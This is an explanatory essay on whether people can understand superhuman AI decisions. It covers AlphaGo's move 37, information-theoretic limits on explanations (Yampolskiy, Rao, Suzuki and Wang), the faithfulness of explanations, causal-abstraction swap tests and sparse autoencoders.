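# Can Humans Understand the Decisions of Superhuman AI? Explanation, Faithfulness and the Limits of Human Bandwidth

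## What it means to explain, understand and check an AI's decision

A modern AI system, such as a chatbot or a Go program, carries out billions of small arithmetic operations to produce a single output, too many for anyone to read through. No engineer wrote down the rules behind these operations; the system learned them in training. People who use such a system, or who have to answer for it, usually want an explanation, meaning a readable account of why the system produced that output. Researchers in explainable AI and interpretability try to provide one. This gets harder once a system outperforms every person at its task, because no expert can then work out the right answer alone and compare it with the system's.

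### Move 37

The best-known decision of this sort is a move in the board game Go. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo put a stone on the fifth line from the edge. Players call this move a shoulder hit and normally make it closer to the side of the board. One viewer recalls in the online discussion *what was so great about move 37* that Michael Redmond, a top-ranked professional commentating in English, put the stone on his display board and then shifted it because he assumed somebody had entered the move wrongly. Quartz's *It’s not a human move* reports that others took it for a glitch. Lee thought for more than twelve minutes before he replied. He lost that game, and he lost the match by four games to one.

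In one sense there is no mystery about how AlphaGo arrived at the move. Dean (2026), in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later*, lays out the parts. A policy network takes the board and returns a probability for each possible move. A value network takes a board and returns an estimate of the chance of winning from there. DeepMind first trained the policy on about 30 million moves by strong players on an online Go server, so its probabilities amount to a guess at what a strong human would do. During a game, a search ties the two networks together. The program plays promising lines forward on an internal board, scores the resulting positions with the value network and with fast simulated games, and passes the scores back up the tree. At each branch it follows the move with the largest value of

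Q + c · P / (1 + N)

where Q is the average score of the lines already tried through that move, P is the policy's probability for it, N counts how often the search has gone that way, and c is a weight that sets how widely the search explores.

For move 37, P was about 1 in 10,000, which Google published after the match as the chance of a human playing it. This made the second term close to zero, so the choice of the move depended almost entirely on Q. *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* (Bailey, 2017) also argues that the value the search found had to outweigh the low human probability. Redmond knew the figure by the next day. He told the American Go E-Journal that a programmer had found it in the files, but that he still did not really understand the mechanics.

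### Four questions in one "why"

Asking why AlphaGo played move 37 can mean asking at least four things: whether anyone can state the system's reasons (explanation), whether a person can understand that statement (comprehension), whether a person can predict what the system will do next (prediction), and whether a person can confirm that this decision was a good one (verification). These questions have different answers for move 37.

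DeepMind could state the reasons exactly, as a tree of positions with Q, P and N at every branch. That explanation would be faithful, meaning true to the computation that produced the output. But it would be nearly useless to a Go player, because the decisive numbers come from the value network and the tree doesn't show why one board scored above another. Players want reasons in the vocabulary of Go. In *Innovations of AlphaGo*, Baker and Fan (2017) explained the program's general style in those terms, attributing its strength to "influence", the effect of stones on the area around them. (Fan Hui was the European champion who had lost to AlphaGo 5–0.) They conceded that nobody can measure influence exactly, and that the value network considers all the stones at once. Their account is plausible, meaning that it convinces a reader. But they based it on the games alone, so it doesn't establish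 whether anything inside the network corresponds to influence.

Understanding needs to be tested, because people can easily feel they have followed an explanation when they haven't. The person who opened the online discussion, a novice at Go, proposed a good test: after studying the explanation, look at a series of similar boards, pick out those that call for a move of this kind, and say exactly where to play it and why. The novice offered $50, perhaps $100, for an explanation that would bring someone close to that in eight hours at most. David Wu, the main developer of KataGo, a strong open-source Go program, replied that the move probably has no practical verbal explanation. The lines that follow from it are fairly simple, but it is hard to judge whether the resulting shapes will turn out well over the next 50 to 100 moves, and Wu thinks professionals acquire that judgement mostly through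 practice and feedback. In Wu's view, a verbal explanation would tend to end people's curiosity without being useful. This is only one expert's opinion, though Wu is unusually well placed to judge, and an explanation that nobody has tried might still work.

Yudkowsky (2016) argues in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo’s Wins* that anyone who could predict exactly where a superhuman player will move could play as well as it does. Predicting that it will win takes no such skill, so a spectator can be sure of the result without knowing any of the moves that will lead to it. In practice people can anticipate some moves. Leech points to a DeepMind figure for AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 successor that learned without human games, in which the network's top-ranked move matched a human professional's in about half of positions, at best. Even strong players can be caught out by the rest. Shin Jinseo, the world's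 top-ranked player, practises with Go programs for more than ten hours a day, yet KataGo's third move in a match in July 2026 took him completely by surprise. He told reporters afterwards that two moves had wiped out everything he had prepared, according to 羊城晚报's *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (2026).

Move 37 was a good move, but it was not the only good one, nor the turning point of the game. Winning the game proves little, since AlphaGo won four games out of five and might well have won this one with another move. Better evidence comes from analysis with later and stronger programs. Wu reports that the evaluation of the position hardly changes around that point, that Lee's reply was fine, and that both players had other moves about equally good. A recent KataGo network gives the move a probability of roughly 25 per cent before any search. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) adds that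 KataGo would have made one exchange first and then played on the same spot. Hassabis (2026), who leads DeepMind, calls the move decisive in *From games to biology and beyond*, because about a hundred moves later the stone stood in exactly the right position. Wu's account deserves more weight, because anyone can download KataGo and rerun the position. But people who check the move this way are relying on another program whose judgement they cannot follow either, and which they trust because of its record.

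In more ordinary cases, too, a person can have some of these four things without the others. A pocket calculator gives the square root of 1,522,756 as 1,234. Its owner may have no idea how the chip extracts roots, but can confirm the answer by multiplying 1,234 by itself. Suppose a bank's model turns down a loan, and the bank tells the applicant that her credit history is too short. She understands this easily and finds it reasonable. If the model actually relied on her postcode, she has understood a false account, and waiting two years for a longer history will not get her the loan. A hospital that admits every patient over 65 follows a rule that anybody can state, understand and use to predict admissions, but knowing the rule is not enough to tell whether admission was right for a particular patient. People can also predict a system's behaviour without knowing the true reasons for it. Yudkowsky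 recalls that people used to describe early chess programs by their habits, such as a tendency to move the queen a lot. These descriptions were of some use to opponents who had never seen the code, but they stopped working as the programs improved.

Players can lose games by mistaking a general forecast of a machine's strength for a check on a particular decision. In 1997 Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, resigned the second game of his rematch with IBM's computer Deep Blue in a position that later turned out to be a draw. According to a report reproduced in Wei's *Chasm of comprehension*, Kasparov said afterwards that the machine had played so brilliantly that he assumed it would have ruled the draw out. He relied on its general strength instead of checking the position. AlphaGo's fourth game against Lee shows why that is risky, because the program went wrong after Lee's 78th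 move and lost. Yudkowsky, who had written most of his essay before that game, added a note calling the program "superhuman with bugs". He thought most of its odd-looking moves were too good for people to follow and a few were simply bad, but the two kinds look alike to a spectator.

A game of Go ends with a score, but a decision about parole or a welfare benefit may never have a clear result to check it against. The person affected also has an interest in having the decision explained and being able to contest it. Tshilidzi Marwala argues in United Nations University's *Rational Opacity* (2026) that a statistically optimal decision can still be unjust if nobody can explain or contest it. On that view, verification, however reliable, cannot wholly replace explanation.

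### Networks, tokens and reasoning traces

AlphaGo's policy and value functions are neural networks, and so are the language models behind chatbots. A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. Its parameters are the numbers that training adjusts and that then stay fixed. The arithmetic runs in layers. In the simplest design, a layer takes in a list of numbers h and computes a new list

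h′ = f(Wh + b)

where W and b hold the layer's parameters and f is a simple function, such as one that replaces every negative number with zero. The next layer starts from h′. An activation is the list of numbers that the network holds at one layer and one position while it computes, where a position is a point on the board for a Go network and a place in the text for a language model. Parameters are the same for every input. Activations change with each one, which is why research into a particular decision so often turns to them.

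A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It converts each token of the text so far into a list of numbers and passes the lists through its layers, which also mix in information from earlier tokens. It then outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again. OpenAI's GPT-3, a 2020 model whose dimensions are public, has 175 billion parameters in 96 layers. For each token, every layer outputs an activation, which is a list of 12,288 numbers. Across all the layers, that is more than a million numbers per token.

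Many current models write out their working, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before they give their answer. Each token in the trace goes back into the network as input, so the answer can depend on what the trace contains. But the network reduces a million or so activations to one token at each step, so the trace is not a full record of them. If a user asks for an explanation after the answer, the model produces it in the same way, token by token. Nothing in this procedure guarantees that either text is faithful, so researchers have to test that by experiment.

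### What counts as superhuman

A system is superhuman at a task if it does that task better than the best people. It can still make mistakes at that task, and it may be worse than people at others. Calculators have been superhuman at arithmetic for decades, and chess programs had been superhuman at chess for years when Yudkowsky wrote in 2016. Nate Morse, a Go teacher whom Lantz interviewed in August 2026 in *go lives*, says that professionals regularly play the program FineArt with a two-stone handicap in their favour, worth about 18 points at the start. He estimates that FineArt still wins around 90 per cent of these games. Shin had the same handicap against KataGo and won their match by two games to one, which astonished Morse. The organisers had turned down some of KataGo's settings, and nobody took the result to mean that Shin would win without a handicap.

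Comparing AI with human experts can be harder outside games. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 solved the prediction of proteins' three-dimensional shapes in 2020, but as the novice in the move 37 discussion remarked, there were no human experts at this task for it to beat. AI is now also superhuman in at least some of mathematics, since it has proved theorems that mathematicians had tried and failed to prove.

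The best Go programs are far ahead of top professionals in judging a whole board and estimating who stands better. Their advantage in calculation is less clear. Morse judged Shin the better calculator in all three games, and Wu agrees that top professionals can occasionally out-calculate the best programs when the tactics get sharp. This difference matters for explanation because a player can replay a calculated line move by move, while a program's judgement comes out as a single number. In the second game of 2016, Hassabis said afterwards, AlphaGo's estimate favoured it from about the halfway point, while the American Go E-Journal reported that the professional commentators could not tell who was ahead. The estimate was right, as far as anyone can tell, but it did not teach anyone more about Go.

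Information about the activations reaches a person only through a narrow channel of words, figures and diagrams. The channel's bandwidth is the rate, in bits per second, at which information gets through. Does the channel limit what anyone can explain about a decision? And can a short explanation be faithful to a large computation if it must leave out nearly all of that computation?

People who have thought about move 37 disagree about how bad the prospects are. Wei expects us to face the most powerful AI much as an ant faces a human being. The novice who wanted the explanation expects understanding to rise fairly smoothly with effort, even in very hard subjects, and notes that a half-hour video can convey a rough idea of a quantum algorithm. Yudkowsky suggests that an eleventh-century builder shown the diagram of an air conditioner would dismiss it as stupid, because he doesn't know how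 pressure relates to heat. The builder has enough bandwidth to take in the diagram at a sitting, but he would need to learn some thermodynamics to understand it. How far people can make up that kind of gap when a system is ahead of everybody is a separate question from how fast they can read.

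## Why an explanation shorter than the system must leave something out

GPT-3 computes more than a million numbers for each token, and somebody who asks why it gave an answer may get 200 words in return. It is tempting to conclude from this mismatch alone that nobody should trust the 200 words. Written out, the argument runs:

1. The decision depends on a very large internal state.
2. Any explanation that a person can read is small.
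3. The explanation therefore loses information about the state.
4. The explanation therefore misleads its reader.

Sarkar (2022), in *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?*, defends only the part of the argument that concerns the loss of information. He treats an explanation of a single prediction as lossy compression, which permanently discards detail, as a JPEG does. Researchers have found in several settings that too much information overwhelms people and defeats the purpose of explaining, so there is a limit to how much an explanation can hold. Models have no such limit, and as they grow, an explanation of the same form has to compress more and leave out more. Sarkar allows that a picture can convey more than a paragraph for the same effort, but the compression ratio for pictures also rises with the size of the model.

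A short written explanation contains far less information than a large model. Two hundred words take up about 1,250 characters, or 10,000 bits at eight bits per character. GPT-3's 175 billion parameters take up 2.8 trillion bits at 16 bits each, which is 280 million times as many.

But a ratio of this kind counts every parameter as something the reader might need. Later in the paper, Sarkar suggests that parameters and activations may be the wrong level to look at. Engineers predict how water flows with the Navier–Stokes equations, which ignore individual molecules. A litre of water contains about 3 × 10²⁵ molecules, but predicting how fast a bath will drain doesn't require knowing the position of any of them. He also mentions the lottery ticket hypothesis, which holds that a large network probably contains a much smaller one that could match its performance if trained alone. If that is right,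 the parameter count overstates how much there is to explain.

An explanation that leaves information out misleads the reader only if the missing information would have changed the answer to the reader's question. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, gives an example where the omission may or may not mislead, depending on the question. A lender's neural network looks at a hundred facts about an applicant and approves or refuses the loan. The system explains a refusal by naming the two most important facts. Yampolskiy objects that the other 98 also contributed, and that the decision might have been different if only those two had counted.

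A short explanation can leave out most of the facts and still tell a person what she needs to know, if the omitted facts could not have changed the decision. Suppose a network uses 100 facts about a loan applicant, in effect adding up a score and refusing anyone below zero. The explanation names only her debts, which count for −40, and her missed payments, which count for −25. If the other 98 facts can never add more than 30 between them, these two guarantee a refusal, and the explanation omits nothing she needs. If the others can add as much as 90, the same explanation would mislead her if she took it to mean that these two facts rule her out, because a neighbour with the same debts and missed payments may well get a loan.

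### Yampolskiy's two claims

Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, goes further than Sarkar and argues for two impossibility results about advanced AI. The first, which he calls unexplainability, is that for some decisions no one can give an explanation that is "both 100% accurate and comprehensible". The second, incomprehensibility, is that for some decisions no human can completely understand any 100% accurate explanation. The two are almost equivalent as he defines them, but he supports them with different arguments. He exempts simple systems, such as a program that plays tic-tac-toe.

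He argues for unexplainability with a dilemma. A system whose decision rests on billions of factors can either simplify its explanation and lose accuracy, or report every factor, which amounts to handing over a copy of the network. He then reduces explaining to lossless compression. There are 2ᴺ strings of N bits and only 2ᴺ − 1 shorter ones, so no method can shorten every string and still recover each of them exactly. Some decisions, encoded as strings, therefore cannot be shortened without loss.

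The counting argument is correct, but it shows only that incompressible strings exist, not that the workings of a particular trained network are among them. Computers routinely compress text and photographs, because these are far from random. Yampolskiy considers that an AI might make only decisions it can explain, and argues that it would then sometimes have to pass over the best one. This assumes that the best decision is sometimes incompressible, which is the claim in dispute.

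His arguments for incomprehensibility concern the reader's limits. He proposes that an ideal explanation is a proof that the decision was correct. For example, a chess program can justify a queen sacrifice by showing that it forces checkmate in 12 moves. But some proofs are too long for anyone to survey. Similarly, one can turn any neural network into a giant tree of "if" statements, and people could read each statement without understanding the whole. He also expects that people could not understand concepts requiring an IQ above about 250, since nobody has ever tested that high, but he cites no experiment for this figure.

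He also uses Gödel's incompleteness theorem to argue that if decisions correspond to mathematical conjectures and explanations to proofs, then some decisions have no explanation, because some true conjectures have no proof. This confuses two of the questions that were separate for move 37, how the program reached its decision and whether the decision was right. A decision that a computer has reached took a finite number of steps, and a log of those steps proves that the program produces that output. Gödel's theorem could at most prevent someone from proving that the decision was right, and only if its rightness depended on one of the unprovable statements.

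Yampolskiy concludes that accuracy and comprehensibility trade off, so that "a non-trivial explanation can't be both accurate and understandable". His own examples suggest a weaker claim, that an understandable explanation may be incomplete but need not be false. When a sacrifice leads to a forced mate in 12, a strong player can follow the moves, and they completely prove that the sacrifice works. He also lists answers adults give small children who ask where babies come from, including that a seed from the father joins an egg from the mother and that the stork brings them. Both answers are short and leave out DNA, but only the stork story is false.

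### Measuring how far a function can shrink

The pigeonhole argument doesn't show which decision procedures have short descriptions. Kolmogorov complexity measures how short a description can be. For a function g, it is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes g on every input, written K(g). Changing the programming language changes K(g) by at most a constant that doesn't depend on g, because a program of fixed length can translate one language into another. No algorithm can compute K in general. Writing a program that computes g proves that K(g) is at most that program's length, but lower bounds usually come from counting arguments.

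A form with 20 boxes, each ticked or blank, can be filled in 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 ways, so a model that approves or refuses each form amounts to a table of 1,048,576 bits. If a model approves every form with at least 12 ticks, the whole table can be generated from the Python test `sum(x) >= 12`, which has 12 characters, or 96 bits, plus a small overhead.

Suppose a second model decides each form by a coin flip, made once and then stored in a table. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard counting bound, which puts the chance that some program shortens n random bits by c bits or more below 1 in 2ᶜ. That chance is negligible even for a saving of 100 bits, so the table almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself. A large enough neural network could memorise either model, and you couldn't tell which from its parameter count alone.

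### Rao's theorem

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, builds a theory of explanation on this measure. An AI system is a function f from inputs to outputs. An explanation is another function g, from the same inputs to the same kind of outputs, which approximates f and which people find interpretable. This makes g a readable surrogate, a simpler model that people inspect in place of the original. Since nobody has a formula for interpretability, Rao uses K as a stand-in and defines the class

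I_k = { g : K(g) ≤ k }

of all functions with a program of at most k bits. It has fewer than 2ᵏ⁺¹ members, because there are fewer than 2ᵏ⁺¹ programs that short. The least error achievable with k bits is

ε_f(k) = the smallest possible error E(f, g) over all g in I_k

For a system f, ε_f(k) is the smallest error E (strictly, the infimum) that an explanation g of length at most k can achieve. E can be the largest disagreement between f and g on any input, or the average disagreement over a probability distribution of inputs. Raising k can only lower ε_f(k) or leave it unchanged.

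Rao's central result, the complexity gap theorem, is that if K(g) is smaller than K(f), then g gives a different output from f on at least one input. The proof takes three lines. Suppose that g agreed with f on every input. Then the shortest program for g would also compute f, so K(f) could be no larger than K(g). But K(g) is smaller than K(f), which is a contradiction. (Rao's statement includes a safety margin of a few bits, which the proof doesn't use.)

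No future method of explanation can get round this. It is also a very modest conclusion, because a single disagreement on a single input satisfies it. Suppose that a third model follows the 12-tick rule except on 1,000 forms picked at random, where it does the opposite. Listing the exceptions takes about 11,500 bits, so no 10,000-bit explanation can match this model everywhere. None can match the coin-flip model everywhere either. The theorem applies in the same way to both, although they differ enormously in how well a short explanation can do:

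| Model | Shortest program | Best agreement from 10,000 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Approve at 12 ticks or more | about 100 bits | 100% |
| Same rule with 1,000 random exceptions | about 11,500 bits | over 99.9% |
| Stored coin flips | about 1,050,000 bits | under 56% |

The figure for the coin flips also comes from counting. There are fewer than 2¹⁰⁰⁰¹ programs of up to 10,000 bits. By a standard inequality, the chance that a given program matches at least a share ½ + a of N coin flips is at most exp(−2a²N). With N = 1,048,576 and a = 0.06, this is below 1 in 2¹⁰⁸⁰⁰. The chance that any of the programs reaches 56 per cent is therefore negligible, so a two-hundred-word explanation of this model can barely improve on guessing.

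Rao states a general theorem that random functions are unexplainable in much this sense. According to the theorem, for a random yes-or-no function of n bits, almost certainly every explanation up to nearly the full length of the table is wrong on at least a quarter of inputs. This is too strong, because a program could store the first three quarters of the table and answer "no" to everything else. It would be wrong on about half of the last quarter, which is an eighth of all inputs. Rao's counting works only for explanations up to about 18 per cent of the table's length, or 189,000 bits for the 20-box form. Anything longer is unlikely to count as a readable explanation, so the conclusion still holds for practical purposes.

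### Where the error falls

The gap theorem holds whether the 1,000 exceptions are forms that nobody ever submits or the forms of real applicants. *The Explainability Trilemma*, a post in the newsletter Burden of Proof, gives the example of a model that classifies retinal scans. A simple explanation could match the model on every scan that a clinic will ever see, and differ only on combinations of measurements that no eye can have. This agreement lasts only as long as the kinds of input stay the same. A new group of patients, a new scanner or someone acting deliberately can produce cases where the explanation and the model disagree.

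Lemma 2.15 in Rao's paper, which seems to rule this possibility out, is false for average error. It states that every explanation with k below K(f) has an error above zero, for both average and worst-case error. Suppose that the first box on the form asks whether the applicant is under ten years old, and that no such child ever applies. The model uses the 12-tick rule when this box is blank and looks up a coin flip stored for that form when it is ticked. Its K is then more than half a million bits, because 524,288 forms have the first box ticked. Yet the 12-tick rule, at about 100 bits, agrees with the model on every form that could arrive, so its average error is zero.

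The proof goes wrong on inputs with probability zero. Rao replaces f with a simplified function f′ that matches it on all the inputs that can occur, and shows that f′ has low complexity. He then claims a contradiction, because adding corrections to f′ would give a description of f that is too short. But here the corrections take half a million random bits, so the description is not too short and there is no contradiction. The lemma holds for worst-case error, and for average error when every possible input has nonzero probability. Rao's further result, that a perfect explanation needs the full K(f) bits, requires the same restriction.

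Even an explanation with zero error may not give the system's reasons, because Rao's explanations only have to imitate its outputs. In the earlier example, a bank blames a short credit history when its model relied on a postcode. If everybody in that postcode has a short history, and nobody elsewhere does, the rule "refuse short histories" reproduces every refusal but is wrong about how the model reached them. An explanation can also give the true reason without imitating anything. In Sarkar's example, an employee explains that he was late because his bus was cancelled and he had to walk. This answers his manager's question, although she couldn't use it to calculate when he will arrive tomorrow.

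### Smooth functions and local explanations

Many models change their output only gradually as the input changes. A function f on d numbers, each between 0 and 1, is L-Lipschitz if

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L · ‖x − y‖

for all inputs x and y, so that L limits how steeply it can rise or fall. Rao shows how to approximate any such function. Cut the space of inputs into a grid with m cells along each side, and store the value of f at the centre of each cell. The error is at most L√d / 2m. To keep it below a tolerance δ takes a number of bits of the order of

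(L/δ)ᵈ · log(L/δ)

which grows exponentially with the number of inputs. With L = 1 and a tolerance of 0.1, two inputs need 64 cells and ten inputs need about a trillion.

This bound gives a length that is always enough, but a particular smooth function may need much less. The average of a thousand inputs, for example, is smooth, and its program fits on one line. Rao offers a matching lower bound on the error, of the order of L / 2^(k/d), and takes it to confirm that the exponential growth is unavoidable. As stated, the lower bound can't be right, because it would apply to a function that always outputs 0.5, which has a short and perfect explanation. Even if it were right, the number of bits it requires for a given error would grow only in proportion to d, not exponentially. The hardest smooth functions do need exponentially many bits. If each cell has a small bump or dip, chosen at random,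 a function with a million cells contains a million coin flips, and the coin-flip argument applies again.

Real inputs may also occupy only a small part of the space. Photographs of faces, for example, are a tiny fraction of all possible arrangements of pixels. Rao shows that when data lie on a lower-dimensional surface, the dimension of that surface replaces d in the exponent. If a thousand measurements vary in only ten independent ways, the exponent falls from 1,000 to 10. This shrinks the grid enormously, but a ten-dimensional grid is still far too large for anyone to read.

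A person who has been refused a loan wants an explanation of her own case more than an account of the whole model. A local explanation has to match f only near one input, while a global one has to match it everywhere. Any good global explanation is also good locally, so the least local error can never exceed the least global error. Rao makes the stronger claim that a local explanation within a distance r of the input needs only about log(Lr/δ) bits, with no exponential growth. He takes this to justify popular tools such as LIME, which fits a simple model to a system's outputs around one case.

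The proof supports this only when r is at most δ/L. The output hardly changes in so small a neighbourhood, so a single stored number is accurate enough. Rao divides a larger neighbourhood into small regions, each with its own stored value, but counts only the bits for the program that looks up the region, not the bits for the values. With ten inputs, L = 1, δ = 0.1 and r = 0.5, there are roughly ten million values to store. In the case the proof does cover, the refused applicant would be told that her score is about 0.3 and that anyone almost identical to her would score about the same. This is short and accurate, but it tells her nothing about why she got that score. LIME at least reports which way each input pushes the score, though Rao's measure of error doesn't count this in its favour.

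### A large network can have a short description

The gap theorem depends entirely on K(f), which can be small even for a large network. If training is deterministic, rerunning it with the same code, data and random seed produces the same network. The code, data and seed together are therefore a program for the network, so K(f) is at most their combined length, however many parameters the network has.

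Finzi and colleagues point to AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned by playing against itself, without any human games. The rules of the game and the training algorithm are both simple to describe. The resulting network is large and superhuman, but it contains hardly any information in terms of Kolmogorov complexity. Rao's theorem therefore rules out very little for AlphaZero, since a perfect explanation in his sense exists that is no longer than the training program. This limit on the explanation's length is much weaker for a language model, because the training data is enormous. Sarkar puts GPT-3's training text at nearly 500 billion tokens.

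Nobody would understand AlphaZero's moves by reading its training code, because they would have to carry out the whole training mentally to get from the code to a single move. K measures only a program's length and ignores how long it takes to run. Finzi and colleagues regard the omission of running time as a defect of the classical theory. They propose measuring how much structure an observer with limited computing power can extract from data, separately from what merely looks random to that observer. For example, the output of a good pseudorandom number generator has a very short program, but no feasible computation can tell it from coin flips without the secret seed. So a system can be incomprehensible despite a small K, and the rule with 1,000 exceptions shows that a usefully accurate summary can exist even when K is large.

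Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, avoid K(f) and start from the difficulty of the task. They call an explanation completely faithful if a fixed program can compute from it the probability of every output, to any precision. This is faithfulness to behaviour, and a stricter demand than most readers would make. For an input x whose correct output is y, they prove that, apart from a logarithmic term and a constant,

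−log Q(y | x) + length of the explanation ≥ C(y | x)

Here Q(y | x) is the probability that the AI gives to y, so the first term is small when the AI performs well. C(y | x) is the length of the shortest program that produces y from x. In the proof, the explanation determines the probabilities, so a code of about −log Q(y | x) bits is enough to identify y. The explanation and the code together form a program that produces y from x, so their combined length can't be less than C(y | x). So if the task is complex and the AI performs well, a short explanation can't be completely faithful.

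The inequality constrains explanations when the correct output is long and intricate, like an essay or an image, but it barely constrains the explanation of a single decision. An approval or refusal takes one bit to write down, and a Go move takes fewer than nine, because the board has 361 points. C(y | x) is then so small that even an empty explanation satisfies the inequality. Suzuki and Wang note that the result also applies to a system's internal workings if the internal states count as part of the output. But the explanation would then have to reproduce all of those states, which nobody who asks for a reason wants. Suzuki and Wang themselves recommend giving up complete faithfulness in most applications and explaining the parts of the behaviour that matter. They leave limits on partly faithful explanations to future work.

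### What regulators can ask for

Rao extends his theory to law with what he calls a regulatory impossibility theorem. He argues that no regulatory framework can at once pursue unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that humans can interpret, and negligible explanation error. *The Explainability Trilemma* restates this as a choice of any two of the three, and criticises European, British and American guidance for not acknowledging the trade-off.

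The proof assumes without justification that unrestricted capability means unlimited K, and that error becomes serious as K grows. AlphaZero is highly capable even though its K is small, and a table of coin flips is useless despite its huge K. Rao's lower bound on the error is the smallest possible difference between two distinct outputs, which stays the same however complex the model becomes. If the model outputs a continuous score, this difference can be arbitrarily close to zero. For a yes-or-no model, the worst-case error reaches its maximum when the explanation is wrong about even one form in a million. The proof shows only that a law cannot require a short explanation to match every possible output of an arbitrarily complex model.

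The laws in question probably don't demand this. Article 13 of the European Union's AI Act, one of Rao's main examples, requires high-risk systems to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output" and use it appropriately. A deployer can do that with an explanation that fails on some inputs, if she knows roughly how often it fails and on which kinds of input. This reading fits better with Rao's more cautious proposal that regulators should state how much error they will tolerate for each purpose, and tolerate less where the stakes are higher. Nobody can calculate the least achievable error ε_f(k) for a real network, since K is uncomputable. But a developer can compare the explanation it offers with the system on a large sample of real cases, and publish how often the two disagree.

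## When a simplified account is still faithful

A published disagreement rate would measure how closely an explanation matches a system's decisions, but the bank's credit-history explanation could match every refusal without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define a faithful explanation as one that accurately reflects the model's reasoning process, and they worry most about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. Suppose a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive but false explanation. The judge may decide the case on grounds that played no part in the prediction, whereas a less persuasive explanation would have aroused suspicion.

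People can't judge whether an explanation is faithful by reading it more carefully, because anyone who could tell whether it matched the model's reasoning would already understand the model. Measuring whether explanations help people do their jobs isn't enough either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words in a text whenever the model is right, and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would do better with this system because they could treat sensible-looking highlights as a sign of a correct answer, even though every highlight would be a false claim about what the model relied on.

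Two other properties are easy to confuse with faithfulness. Completeness is the share of the computation that an explanation covers. "Your debts counted against you" can be faithful while leaving out 99 other facts. Accuracy of imitation, often called fidelity, is how often a readable surrogate gives the same output as the model. Rao's theorem is only about fidelity. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) similarly distinguishes behavioural faithfulness, which requires matching outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, which also requires matching intermediate steps.

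Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that anyone will find a strictly faithful explanation, which they call a "unicorn". They argue that an explanation always loses information, so it must fail to match the model on some inputs. They would rather grade faithfulness, so that a method could count as faithful enough for models that judge film reviews but not for models that answer questions, or for some kinds of input but not others. Grading is sensible, but their reason for it is too pessimistic. As a network with three hidden units can show, an account can lose information and still be exactly right about the part of the computation it describes.

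### Swapping values inside a network

Researchers can stop a neural network at any point, overwrite a number and let the computation continue, which they can't do with a brain or an economy. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) uses such changes to define faithfulness. A small model is faithful to a network if changing a variable in the small model predicts the effect of changing the matching part of the network.

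To make this exact, they assign each variable of the small model its own group of units in the network. Some units may belong to no group. For each group, a rule converts the units' activations into a value of the variable. Together these rules form a projection, a map τ from the large state of the network to the small state of the model, which keeps some distinctions and discards the rest. The small model is an exact abstraction if

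τ(network after change i) = small model after change ω(i)

for every change i to the network that has a counterpart ω(i) in the small model. It must make no difference whether one changes the network and then projects, or projects the change and then runs the small model.

The usual way to test this is an interchange intervention, or swap. The researcher runs the network on two inputs, a base and a source. She then reruns the base, but overwrites one group of units with the values they had for the source. She makes the same swap in the small model and compares the two outputs. The share of swaps on which they agree is the interchange intervention accuracy. If the source is always the same as the base, the swap changes nothing, and the measure is just how often the small model's output matches the network's.

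Take a network that receives two positive numbers, a and b, and returns the larger. It has three hidden units:

u = max(0, a − b)
v = max(0, b − a)
w = a + b
output = (u + v + w) / 2

For the inputs 5 and 3, the units hold 2, 0 and 8, and the output is 5. Two accounts of how the network does this both give the right output for every pair of positive numbers. In the "pick the larger" account, the network checks which number is larger and returns it. This account's projection keeps one fact about u and v, namely whether a is at least as large as b. In the "sum and gap" account, the network adds the gap between the numbers to their sum and halves the result. This account's projection keeps u + v, which is the gap, and w, which is the sum.

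We can distinguish the two accounts by swapping in values of u and v from another input. If we run the network on 5 and 3 but set u and v to 0 and 3, their values for 1 and 4, the output is (0 + 3 + 8) / 2 = 5.5. On the "pick the larger" account, the swap should make the network treat b as the larger number and return 3. On the "sum and gap" account, the gap is now 3 and the sum is still 8, which gives 5.5.

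| Test | Network | "Pick the larger" | "Sum and gap" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run on 5 and 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Same run, with u and v taken from 1 and 4 | 5.5 | 3 | 5.5 |
| All 625 swaps of u and v between pairs of whole numbers from 1 to 5 | | 85 right (13.6%) | 625 right (100%) |

The "sum and gap" account also loses information. The gap is 2 for the inputs 5 and 3 and for the inputs 3 and 5, so it doesn't show which number was larger. This loss is harmless because the network's last step adds u and v together and so doesn't use that information either. The "pick the larger" account keeps that information but leaves out the size of the gap, which the last step does use. It is the more natural description of a network that finds the larger of two numbers. Geiger and colleagues use this network as an illustration and present that account as an exact abstraction, but it fails their own condition.

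They also define an approximate version, in which researchers choose which changes to test and how to measure the error. If researchers tested only swaps between pairs with the same difference a − b, such as (5, 3) and (4, 2), the "pick the larger" account would score 100 per cent. A high score therefore means little without a description of the swaps tested.

### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

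It is obvious which units to group in the three-unit network, but not in a language model, because a single neuron there often responds to many unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons and so spreads each concept over many of them. Researchers have to find better building blocks than neurons, usually called features, before they can test any account.

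A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network used to find features in the activations of one layer. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes how it works. An encoder converts an activation into a list of feature strengths. A decoder then approximately rebuilds the activation by adding up fixed directions, one for each feature, in proportion to those strengths. Training reduces the difference between the original and rebuilt activations while penalizing the use of too many features at once. The result is a large dictionary of directions, only a few of which are used to rebuild any given activation. A person or another model then reads the passages on which a feature is strongest and gives the feature a label, such as "Texas".

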